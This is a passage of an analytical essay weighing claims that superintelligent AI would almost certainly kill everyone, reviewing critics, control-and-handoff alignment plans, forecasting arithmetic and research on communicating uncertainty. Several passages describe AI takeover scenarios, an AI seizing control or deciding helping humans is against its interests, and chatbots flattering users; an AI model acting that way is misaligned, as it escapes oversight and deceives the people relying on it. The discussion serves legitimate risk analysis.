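|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | Sympathetic, but doubts that a takeover would kill everyone | Rejects |
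| Greenblatt | Treats this as the easier claim to defend | Rejects |
| Piper | Unproven | Unproven |
| Collier | Not certain unless AI improves in a sudden jump | Not certain unless AI improves in a sudden jump |
| MacAskill | Seems to doubt it | Rejects |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Rejects, with a 70 percent chance that ordinary training suffices | Rejects |

### Would progress be gradual enough to learn from?

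Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only "one shot at the real test". Collier thinks this follows only if superintelligence is so unlike earlier AI that studying earlier systems teaches us nothing about it. If AI improves step by step, even quickly, researchers can find mistakes in one system and correct them in the next. She points out that AI has improved along fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent a long time between the two.

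Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument does not depend on a sudden jump. Bensinger explains why by describing a ruler who gives a general only one new soldier a day and so might think himself safe from a coup. The army grows smoothly but eventually becomes large enough to overthrow the ruler, and tests of the general's loyalty before that point may not show how he will behave after it. Bensinger thinks slower progress improves humanity's odds about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

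The story shows that a dangerous threshold can exist without a jump, but not how misleading the earlier tests would be. If the ruler had dozens of generals, could read some of their letters and could dismiss any who seemed disloyal, he would still be at risk, but few people would call a coup certain. Kraus complains that the authors never make clear why they expect such a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to win.

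Bensinger concedes that present research is relevant but says it is insufficient. MacAskill replies that the authors then need a reason to be so sure it will stay insufficient, even with the work that future AI systems could do and any extra time that people manage to gain. A commenter asked instead why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient. But MacAskill's argument against near-certainty requires only a reasonable chance that it will be.

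### How good does alignment have to be?

MacAskill also doubts that every flaw in an AI's goals would be fatal. According to Bensinger, he regards present systems as imperfectly aligned rather than catastrophically misaligned. MacAskill reportedly also suggests that even an AI with bad goals might be safe if it disliked risk and kept its promises, because it might prefer making a deal with humans to gambling on a takeover. Bensinger answers that seizing control can be the cautious choice, since an AI might worry that humans would otherwise build a less cautious rival.

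Evidence from present systems is mixed. Collier notes that the most capable AI systems learn from human writing and that their failures have had understandable causes. Chatbots flatter users, for instance, because flattery keeps users on the product. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney notoriously tried to break up Roose's marriage, but behaviour that hostile is now very rare. Kraus adds that evolution, the authors' favourite comparison, had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes.

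Harms thinks AI systems look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm, and that training on human approval teaches them to tell people what they want to hear. He writes that if slaveholders had used this method, their AI would have learned to argue for slavery. Collier accepts that techniques that worked on an old chatbot may fail on far more capable AI. Nobody has tested how large a flaw a superintelligence could have before it became deadly, so it is hard to see what could justify near-certainty either way.

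The title also requires a takeover to kill everyone. Greenblatt, commenting on Raemon's post, argues that a superintelligence could keep people alive using very few resources. He expects a takeover to kill most people on average, but puts the chance that it causes literal extinction at perhaps 30 percent. Someone who accepted that figure and was certain of a takeover would therefore put the chance that everyone dies at only 30 percent. Soares uses "death" more broadly, to include futures in which AI turns humans into something as different from them as dogs are from wolves, or sells digital copies of them to aliens. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "death" means, and both men think such a future would be terrible.

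### Could AI systems help?

Shlegeris and Greenblatt put much of their hope in the AI that comes before superintelligence. In comments on Shlegeris's review, Greenblatt outlines a plan in which developers would first build AI systems at about the level of top human experts, keep them under tight control and study them until they had good reason to trust them. Developers would then hand the safety work over to these systems, which would align slightly more capable successors. Those would align their own, and so on, so people would not have to align a superintelligence directly.

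In one version of the plan, developers have a lead of about two years over their rivals to do all this. Greenblatt thinks a lead of more than one year is only about 25 percent likely. Even if AI development ran at its natural speed, with 5 percent of the effort going to alignment, he guesses a takeover would be about 50 percent likely. He is much more worried than Bentham's Bulldog, but still far from near-certain.

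Bensinger reports the view, drawn partly from a colleague, that humans working with AI that is not yet superhuman would make almost no progress on alignment before a race produced superintelligence. In this view, slightly superhuman AI might do no better, whether it was confidently wrong or visibly stuck, or it might realise that helping was against its interests. One commenter on Shlegeris's review compares Greenblatt's plan to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years.

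Whether near-certainty is justified depends heavily on whether people could check an AI's work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans cannot tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. In an interview that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky points out that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, and asks how they would judge proposals from an alien mind that might be lying.

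That is good evidence that checking is hard, but people can test some proposals instead of arguing about them. Kraus finds it hard to rule out AI that is capable enough to have useful ideas and well-behaved enough not to kill anyone. Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, expects AI to become superhuman at prediction before it becomes superhuman at steering events, which would let people ask it which safety strategies are dangerous. To justify near-certainty, the authors need to show that all such hopes are close to worthless, and they have shown only that none is reliable.

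### Would people stop in time?

Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60 percent chance that, if alignment had failed, people would shut AI down after alarming near-misses, and cites the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Harms replies that countries did not close all their nuclear plants, and that governments frightened by an AI disaster might spend heavily on secret projects of their own. He adds that the AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned afterwards. If each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the chance of all five is 33 percent rather than 60.

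Piper also doubts that anyone would follow a perfect plan for containing a superintelligence, even if security experts designed one, given that the United States cannot stop its most valuable chips from reaching its main rival. But she thinks the case for acting before there is further proof depends on the claim that a company could stumble into superintelligence overnight, which she calls the weakest part of the book.

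Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus replies that this claim would need a book of its own. The claim also matters less to their thesis than it seems to, because the thesis is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. Oliver Habryka, another commenter on Shlegeris's review, thinks the qualified claim is straightforwardly true, yet gives perhaps a 5 to 15 percent chance that slightly superhuman AI will help humanity agree to hold off on superintelligence for a long time. These views are consistent because such an agreement would delay superintelligence. But Roose's 99.5 percent leaves almost no room for that outcome.

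### What near-certainty requires

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the phrase "survival story" for an account of how humanity might avoid destruction by AI. In the alignment story, for example, AI becomes extremely powerful but shares human values. Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe must be nearly certain that every such story is false.

Suppose there are five independent ways to avert disaster, and each has a 20 percent chance of working. Disaster happens only if all five fail, and the probability of that is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The required pessimism rises quickly from there:

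| Chance that each of five independent ways works | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent therefore has to give each way of avoiding it about a 1 percent chance, and someone at Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent has to give each about 0.1 percent.

A fair objection is that the five ways to survive are not independent. If alignment is extremely hard, ordinary training, better methods and help from AI may all fail for the same reason. Dependence makes catastrophe more likely, but only up to a point. If all five ways work in the same 20 percent of cases, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. The chance of survival is always at least as high as the chance that the most promising way works, so someone who puts catastrophe at 95 percent cannot give any single way more than a 5 percent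 chance, however closely the ways are connected.

This arithmetic shows what a person who holds the belief must also accept, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Some ways to avert a disaster really do have only a one in a thousand chance of working, and a list of five such plans should not reassure anyone. Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy, but a critic doesn't need many steps to stay below 95 percent, because one plan with a real 10 percent chance of working is enough.

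### Can anyone be so sure about something new?

In the comments on Raemon's post, Neel Nanda reads the book as claiming that people will die with more than 98 percent probability if superintelligence comes on the current path. He thinks more than 20 percent is easy to defend, but that the situation is too complicated and the data too thin to justify 98 percent. Many of the book's arguments strike him as possibly true and possibly false, and his objection doesn't depend on any particular story of how people survive. Raemon would rather know which step of the argument Nanda rejects, but Nanda doesn't have to reject one, because a person can find every step plausible and still be far from sure of the conclusion.

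One reply is that some unprecedented events are easy to predict. Nobody has dropped the Eiffel Tower into the Atlantic, but everybody knows it would sink. That forecast is safe because it applies a well-tested theory and the details hardly matter. There is no comparable theory of what goals a superintelligence would have. Bensinger himself compares alignment research to alchemy, and a field that immature has no tested laws for pessimists to rely on either.

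Someone who knows little about how an attempt will go can still be confident that it will fail if few outcomes would count as success. If people who knew nothing about rockets tried to land one on the moon at the first attempt, they would almost certainly fail, and an observer could predict this without knowing which part would break. The authors think alignment is similar. MacAskill thinks imperfect alignment might be good enough, in which case many more outcomes would count as success. The comparison with a moon landing is therefore persuasive only to someone who already thinks alignment has to be very precise.

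Another reply is that giving catastrophe a low probability is also a confident claim. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives misaligned AI a 2.6 percent chance of causing catastrophe, so he is 97.4 percent sure that it will not. Harms suggests that this arguably makes him more confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. A commenter objected that 2.6 percent is close to the 5 percent median among AI researchers, and that Bentham's Bulldog admits to being very unsure of his figure.

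Someone who knows nothing about the fifty horses in a race should give each a 2 percent chance of winning, and so should be 98 percent sure that any particular horse will lose. Ignorance can therefore lead to very high credence as well as very low. This reasoning supports near-certainty of catastrophe only if survival is like the single horse. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe think it is, because few of the goals an AI might have would leave people alive. Their critics think the single horse is catastrophe, which would require a series of failures that people are trying to prevent. Counting possibilities cannot settle this, because developers do not draw an AI's goals at random and the failures may not be independent.

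The reply is therefore a good objection to people who give a tiny number only because nothing like this has happened before, since their ignorance should make them less sure of safety. But ignorance does not support a risk estimate of 95 percent, because uncertainty about whether an argument is sound also limits how much that argument should change a person's estimate. Suppose a reader thinks the risk is 99 percent if the book's argument is sound and 20 percent if it has a serious flaw. If she is 80 percent sure the argument is sound, her overall estimate is about 83 percent. To reach 95 percent, she has to be about 95 percent sure the argument is sound.

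McCluskey advises people to read the book with Clarke's First Law in mind. The law states that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call something impossible. He takes the book's warnings about what AI could do seriously, but thinks its authors are overconfident in dismissing certain safety strategies. Clarke's law is only a rule of thumb, but near-certainty of catastrophe depends on dismissing those strategies.

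### What a careful newcomer should conclude

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he had avoided the subject partly because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. He began to study it after agreeing to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman had founded. He read the book within 24 hours, found it better than reviews had led him to expect, and used it to organise his own thinking.

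In January 2025, Gowers recorded a three-hour debate with Yudkowsky that was never released. He mainly argued that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks he offered little more than first-layer arguments, the ones that occur to people when they begin to think about a subject. The second layer is the standard replies to those arguments, and the third is the answers to those replies. He wants people who dismiss the danger to learn at least the second. But he does not try to persuade anyone of a particular position on the risk, because he is "far too uncertain".

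Harms thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should make anyone extremely confident. He says the authors' own pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none.

That experience is evidence, but its strength depends on how likely they were to succeed if a solution existed. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that alignment has a workable solution, and that a small group would have had a 50 percent chance of finding one by now if one existed. The group's failure should lower her estimate to 33 percent. It should lower her estimate to 5 percent only if the group would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding an existing solution. Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Nanda also work on the problem, and all three reject near-certainty.

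## Is a single probability the right way to state this uncertainty?

Most experts express their uncertainty as a single number. Hinton usually gives 10 to 20 percent, though Axios quotes him calling such estimates a "wild guess" in an August 2026 CNN interview. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the 10 percent figure as "not grounded on science".

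Hinton answered in October that he had not been predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, he compared the risk to a bus that nobody would board if told it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. A rough figure is good enough for that decision, since most people would stay off at 3 percent too. But the comparison makes the figure for AI sound better founded than it is, because people can estimate a bus's risk from past crashes.

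People also change the outcome or deadline attached to a percentage when they repeat it. Hinton uses 10 to 20 percent for AI taking control in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, but Constantin attaches the figure to AI wiping out humanity, and Scribner attaches it to societal collapse. Critics make similar mistakes, as when Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, although Hubinger wrote "within the next decade".

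### No past cases, no theory, no track record

The fullest case against using these numbers in government is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The two computer scientists do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that forecasters of AI existential risk have none of these.

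Asteroid risk is an example of a probability that can be justified. Nobody has recorded an impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming. There is no comparable physics of technological progress or government, and past animal extinctions are little help in predicting whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

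The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The written reasons included little quantitative modelling of how powerful AI might turn out badly. One scenario was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

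They argue that a good record on other questions would not help much, because mistakes about rare events barely change ordinary scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never states a probability below 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95 percent sure of seeing the cautious forecaster score worse, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened.

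Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough. Researchers could therefore measure skill at forecasting rare events, though that skill might not carry over to forecasts about AI.

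Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of self-selection and partly because a high P(doom) can signal commitment in the AI safety community. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. They weaken this last point in a footnote, where they say that the score rewards reporting the mean, which is the forecaster's honest probability of catastrophe, not an exaggeration.

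Their political argument is stronger. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine. If it stops a company from releasing an AI model openly because of a 10 percent risk of extinction, the company can fairly ask how that figure was reached, and a forecaster's intuition is a poor justification.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A commenter asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also work if the risk is high. Policies should, but one with drawbacks small enough to be worth accepting when the risk is negligible may do very little if the risk turns out to be high.

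Shendruk quotes the essay two years later, in September 2026, and calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", adding that averaging many hunches produces another baseless number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that probabilities can help technical people compare and revise their beliefs. But Gold objects that other listeners assume an expert's percentage is based on data, like an epidemiologist's estimate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Axios describes the same gap between speaker and listener, noting that people inside an AI company can use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

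### What are the forecasts for?

Harford asks what people want from a forecast. Some predictions are small talk, and others are bids for attention or reputation. Harford also tells of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France had decided to execute. The king first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer saved his life by replying that he would die three days before the king, though the prediction was worthless as information about the future.

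Other forecasts help people decide, but even an accurate one can leave out what they need to know. Planners at a large mainframe maker once forecast world demand for computing power. Harford allows that their figures might have been perfect, but they had not considered whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew P(doom) was exactly 10 percent would still not know whether to prepare for an engineered pathogen, an automated war or a gradual loss of political control.

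### Belief, plausibility and the die

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, thinks experts should state their ignorance separately from any probability they give. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he argues that probability suits questions about which face of a die will come up but not questions about what is written on the faces, and that uncertainty about AI is mostly of the second kind.

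Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star on it, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. She can now answer three questions about the next roll:

| Measure | Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | How strongly does the evidence support a star? | One side of six definitely has a star | 1/6 |
| Probability | How likely is a star? | One of the three sides she has seen has a star | 1/3 |
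| Plausibility | How much room does the evidence leave for a star? | Only two sides definitely lack one | 4/6 |

"Belief" has a technical meaning here, different from credence. The answer of 1/3 assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If each hidden side instead had an even chance of a star, the probability would be 2.5/6, or about 42 percent. Belief and plausibility can be calculated without assuming anything about the hidden sides.

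Lohn writes an expert's view of AI catastrophe as [C, N, I], three numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I, or everything except the evidence against it. For a star on the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, Lohn divides C by C + N, which gives 1/3 for the die.

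An expert who says "25 percent" could therefore mean very different things:

| Triplet | Probability, C/(C + N) | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

An expert with the triplet in the top row thinks that she knows all she needs to and that the rest is chance, while an expert with the triplet below it has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who heard only "25 percent" could not tell them apart, even though funding research would be much more useful in the second case.

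Lohn points out that, by the same arithmetic, the sceptics and the concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent, even though their probabilities were 250 times apart. The triplets would be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned experts, so the groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they do not know. This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the reasons the groups gave suggest that their levels of belief differed too.

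### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 15 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. An analyst who wants to combine these estimates must first decide what the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean.

If they mean ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and the analyst remains ignorant only where both experts are, so the combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Combined belief is therefore 0.32, higher than either expert's, and plausibility is 1.

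If the remainders mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one by each part of the other:

| | 20% expert: catastrophe (0.2) | 20% expert: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **15% expert: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| **15% expert: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

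The two standard rules treat the total conflict of 0.29 differently. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32 percent. Dempster's rule discards it and divides what is left by 1 − 0.29, or 0.71. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so belief, plausibility and probability are all 4.2 percent.

The rules combine expert estimates of 15 and 20 percent into about 4 percent, which is lower than either estimate. This is because they treat each expert as having strong, independent evidence that no catastrophe will happen, and two such pieces of evidence are more convincing than one.

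An analyst can also take a middle course and treat each expert as only 30 percent reliable. This scales down the weight on each expert's estimates and assigns the other 70 percent to ignorance, giving [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Dempster's and Yager's rules then produce nearly the same result. Belief is about 8 percent under both, and plausibility is 58 percent under Dempster's rule and 59 percent under Yager's.

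When experts have studied the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling instead, which takes a geometric average of their numbers and rescales the results to add up to one. With the 30 percent reliability, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. For the two experts with no ignorance, it gives about 17 percent, which is between their own estimates. This seems the better method for AI catastrophe, because most experts have read the same few arguments and so their estimates are not independent.

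### Problems with the proposal

The formula C/(C + N) is the weakest part because it leaves out how much is unknown. Lohn suggests that some people who say "25 percent" mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], which stands for some evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal unknown. The formula turns that triplet into 0.25/0.25, a probability of 1. It also gives a probability of 1 for [0.001, 0, 0.999], where there is almost no evidence for catastrophe.

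One of Lohn's examples has this problem. A witness who is 80 percent reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The triplet for his guilt is [0.8, 0, 0.2], since an unreliable accusation is not evidence of innocence. Lohn says that the probability of guilt is above 80 percent and that nobody can tell how far above, but the formula gives 100 percent.

Splitting ignorance evenly between the two outcomes avoids that absurdity and turns [0.25, 0, 0.75] into 62.5 percent. But it turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50 percent, so that triplet would no longer represent 25 percent. An even split is also arbitrary. If the analyst listed takeover, war, pandemic and no catastrophe as four separate outcomes, someone completely ignorant would have to give catastrophe 75 percent.

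For experts who assign nothing to ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies their odds, which is correct only if each expert would have said 50 percent before seeing any evidence. Two experts who started there and now say 15 and 20 percent have both found evidence against catastrophe, and the rule combines their estimates into about 4 percent. If they had both started at 1 percent, their evidence would instead point toward catastrophe, and combining it would give odds of (15/85 × 20/80) / (1/99), or a probability of about 81 percent.

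Plausibility also cannot help a government choose which disaster to prepare for, because when little is known, almost any unprecedented disaster has a plausibility near 100 percent. Lohn expects some "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and thinks they may motivate stronger policies. But the numbers may also mislead people, because many would take "99.7 percent plausible" to mean "almost certain".

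Lohn admits that the choice of combination rule changes the answer, that no rule is always best, and that some results are paradoxical. Suppose one expert gives 99 percent to an AI takeover and 1 percent to a pandemic, while another gives 99 percent to no catastrophe and 1 percent to a pandemic. Dempster's rule makes the pandemic certain, because it is the only outcome both experts consider possible. Lohn also concedes that belief and plausibility are, like probability, attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts may be worse at judging them than probabilities because they have had less practice.

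His practical recommendation is modest and holds up against most of these objections. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. Experts can give useful answers to both questions in words, without any of the combination rules.

### Ranges and distributions

A range is a simpler way to admit doubt. In 2025 Hinton said the chance of AI taking over was very likely between 1 and 99 percent, and that nearly all experts could agree on this. In his BBC interview in September 2026, he said it would be foolish to put the chance that AI kills everyone at only 1 percent, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is consistent with his view that nobody can make a sensible estimate, if he is surer that 1 percent is too low than he is of any higher figure.

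The meaning of a range is often unclear. Carlsmith got his range of 1 to 40 percent by trying low and high values for each of his steps, while Hinton's 10 to 20 percent takes other people's opinions into account. Someone else might give a range because her estimate changes from day to day. A range wide enough to be safely correct may also be useless, since a government that knew only that the risk was between 1 and 99 percent could defend almost any policy.

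A full distribution, like the one Bates produced in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, shows which parts of the range are more likely. People who must decide now usually need only its mean, but the rest of the distribution matters to those who can learn more before deciding.

A single probability doesn't show how much an expert would gain from further research. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units and would completely prevent a catastrophe that costs 100, so it is worth buying if the risk is above 10 percent. Two experts both put the risk at 15 percent. One thinks no research could change that figure. The other thinks the true risk is either 1 percent or 29 percent, with equal chances, and that research could show which. Without research, both should buy the precaution. With it, the second expert would skip the precaution if the risk were 1 percent, for an expected loss of 1, and buy it if the risk were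 29 percent. Her average cost would fall from 10 to 5.5, so the research would be worth up to 4.5 units to her and nothing to the first expert.

Lohn objects to distributions because analysts often have to impose a shape, such as a bell curve, that the evidence doesn't justify. The resulting smooth curve can look even more like a measurement than a single number does.

### Why give a number at all?

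The usual alternative to a number is a word, but people interpret the same word very differently. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to common expressions of likelihood, and for some expressions their answers varied widely.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent. But the ambiguous part of her statement was the word "techno-optimist". Narayanan and Kapoor say 15 percent is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a limit near 0.015 percent. Without the numbers, Khan and her critics might all have called themselves optimists and never noticed how much they disagreed. Similarly, the sceptic in the adversarial collaboration who called 1 percent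 a high risk and a concerned colleague at 20 percent could both have signed a statement that the risk was serious.

Numbers also make it easier to see a change of mind. In late January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 45 percent on the day he spoke and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The estimates showed how fast the perceived danger was growing, which Biden's phrase could not. The example supports P(doom) only to a limited extent, because the invasion question had a near deadline and forecasters could learn from many past wars.

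Another argument is that people who refuse to state a probability act on one anyway. Suppose a rule would cost $50 billion and might prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. Judged by expected cost alone, the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than half a percentage point. An official who rejects it on cost grounds is acting as if the reduction is smaller than that, and it seems better for her to say so and let others argue. But her decision shows only that she puts the reduction below half a point, so she doesn't need a precise figure. She might also reject the rule for a reason unrelated to probability, such as the belief that governments should not impose it without better evidence.

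### What each format tells a decision-maker

Imagine an official who would support a costly precaution if the risk of catastrophe were above 5 percent. An expert could describe the risk to her in several ways:

| Format | The expert's answer | What the official learns | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "A serious risk" | The expert is worried | Whether the risk is above 5 percent |
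| Single probability | 10 percent | It is | How much evidence supports the figure, and whether research might change it |
| Range | 2 to 30 percent | The expert is not sure that it is | Which part of the range is more likely |
| Distribution | Equal chances of 1 and 19 percent | The average is 10 percent, but research might show that the precaution is unnecessary | Whether evidence supports this shape |
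| Triplet | [0.02, 0.18, 0.8] | The expert knows little, and most of what she knows points to safety | An agreed probability: Lohn's formula gives 10 percent, and an even split of ignorance gives 42 |

If the official can ask for only one of these, the single probability is probably the most useful, because only it answers her question directly. A sentence or two about the evidence on each side would supply much of what it leaves out. The distribution is worth the extra effort when she can wait for research.

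She can't tell from any of the five answers how much good the precaution would do, because she needs one estimate with it and one without it. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that engineers are sure to deflect. The probability of disaster is close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a terrible mistake.

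## How can someone express alarm without claiming near-certainty?

How much alarm a risk justifies depends on its probability and on how bad the outcome would be. People insure their houses against fire even though they don't expect one, and an official who would act on a 5 percent risk of catastrophe does not need experts to say it is nearly certain. What to do about the risk also depends on what the available precautions cost and how well they work.

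### What a given probability justifies

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Judged by expected losses alone, a precaution is worth buying if

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × 1,000 > cost of the precaution

Suppose outside testing of new AI models costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk. It pays when 100 times the probability is more than 1, which means above 1 percent. A halt to advanced AI development costs 300 units and removes nine tenths of the risk, so it pays when 900 times the probability is more than 300, or above about 33 percent. The net gains at different credences are:

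| Probability of catastrophe | Net gain from testing | Net gain from a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (the 2023 sceptics' final median) | −0.9 | −299 |
| 5% (the median AI researcher) | +4 | −255 |
| 10% | +9 | −210 |
| 90% | +89 | +510 |

People who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and those who put it at 90 percent agree about testing but disagree about the halt. Someone at 10 percent who wants testing therefore has no need to exaggerate, and a sceptic only has to accept a 1 percent chance to support testing too. Someone who thinks any figure from 2 to 30 percent is defensible can be confident that testing is worthwhile while expecting no catastrophe.

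These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Some people count extinction as a far greater loss because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. If the loss is 100,000 units, testing is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.01 percent, and the halt when it is above a third of a percent. The person who puts the risk at 10 percent should then support both, and even the sceptic should support testing. But high stakes can also count against a halt, since careful developers might stop while reckless ones carried on. If a halt added five percentage points to the risk of some equally bad outcome, it would never be worthwhile when the original risk was below about 5.6 percent, however high the stakes.

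A halt may also only delay the danger. Suppose development eventually resumes, and safety research done in the meantime removes a third of the original risk instead of nine tenths. A halt that gives up 300 units is then worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above 90 percent, so for the most worried person in the table, the expected gains only equal the losses. If the research removes a quarter of the risk, no probability is high enough. A short pause might give up much less, though. If it gives up 100 units and removes a third of the risk, it is worthwhile above 30 percent, even without counting the value of the extra years. Two people who assign the same probability to catastrophe can therefore disagree about a pause because they expect different amounts of progress from safety research during it.

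### How audiences react to admitted doubt

An expert might still exaggerate for fear that people will ignore anyone who admits to being unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this idea in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

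In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom as 1,484,000. Some participants saw only that figure, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust in both the number and the people who wrote the report, while the range did not significantly reduce trust in either.

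The results below pool the four online experiments and give effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Effect on | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a sentence admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
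| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Adding only the word "estimated" did not make a number seem uncertain. In the third experiment, giving a range significantly reduced trust in the number when there was no central estimate, but not when there was one, though the pooled results show a small loss of trust even then. People hostile to immigration trusted migration statistics less overall, but admitting uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

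These were all facts about the past or present, while an estimate of AI catastrophe is about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) addressed that difference during the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent made the number seem at most slightly less trustworthy and did not affect trust in its source. In another study, of 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, a range did little harm to trust whether the statistic was about current or projected deaths. Saying that a number was uncertain, without saying by how much, could reduce trust in both the number and its source.

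In one study cited by Kerr and colleagues, however, people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Kerr and colleagues also warn that their own sentence about uncertainty didn't indicate how large the uncertainty was, so its vagueness may have caused the negative effect.

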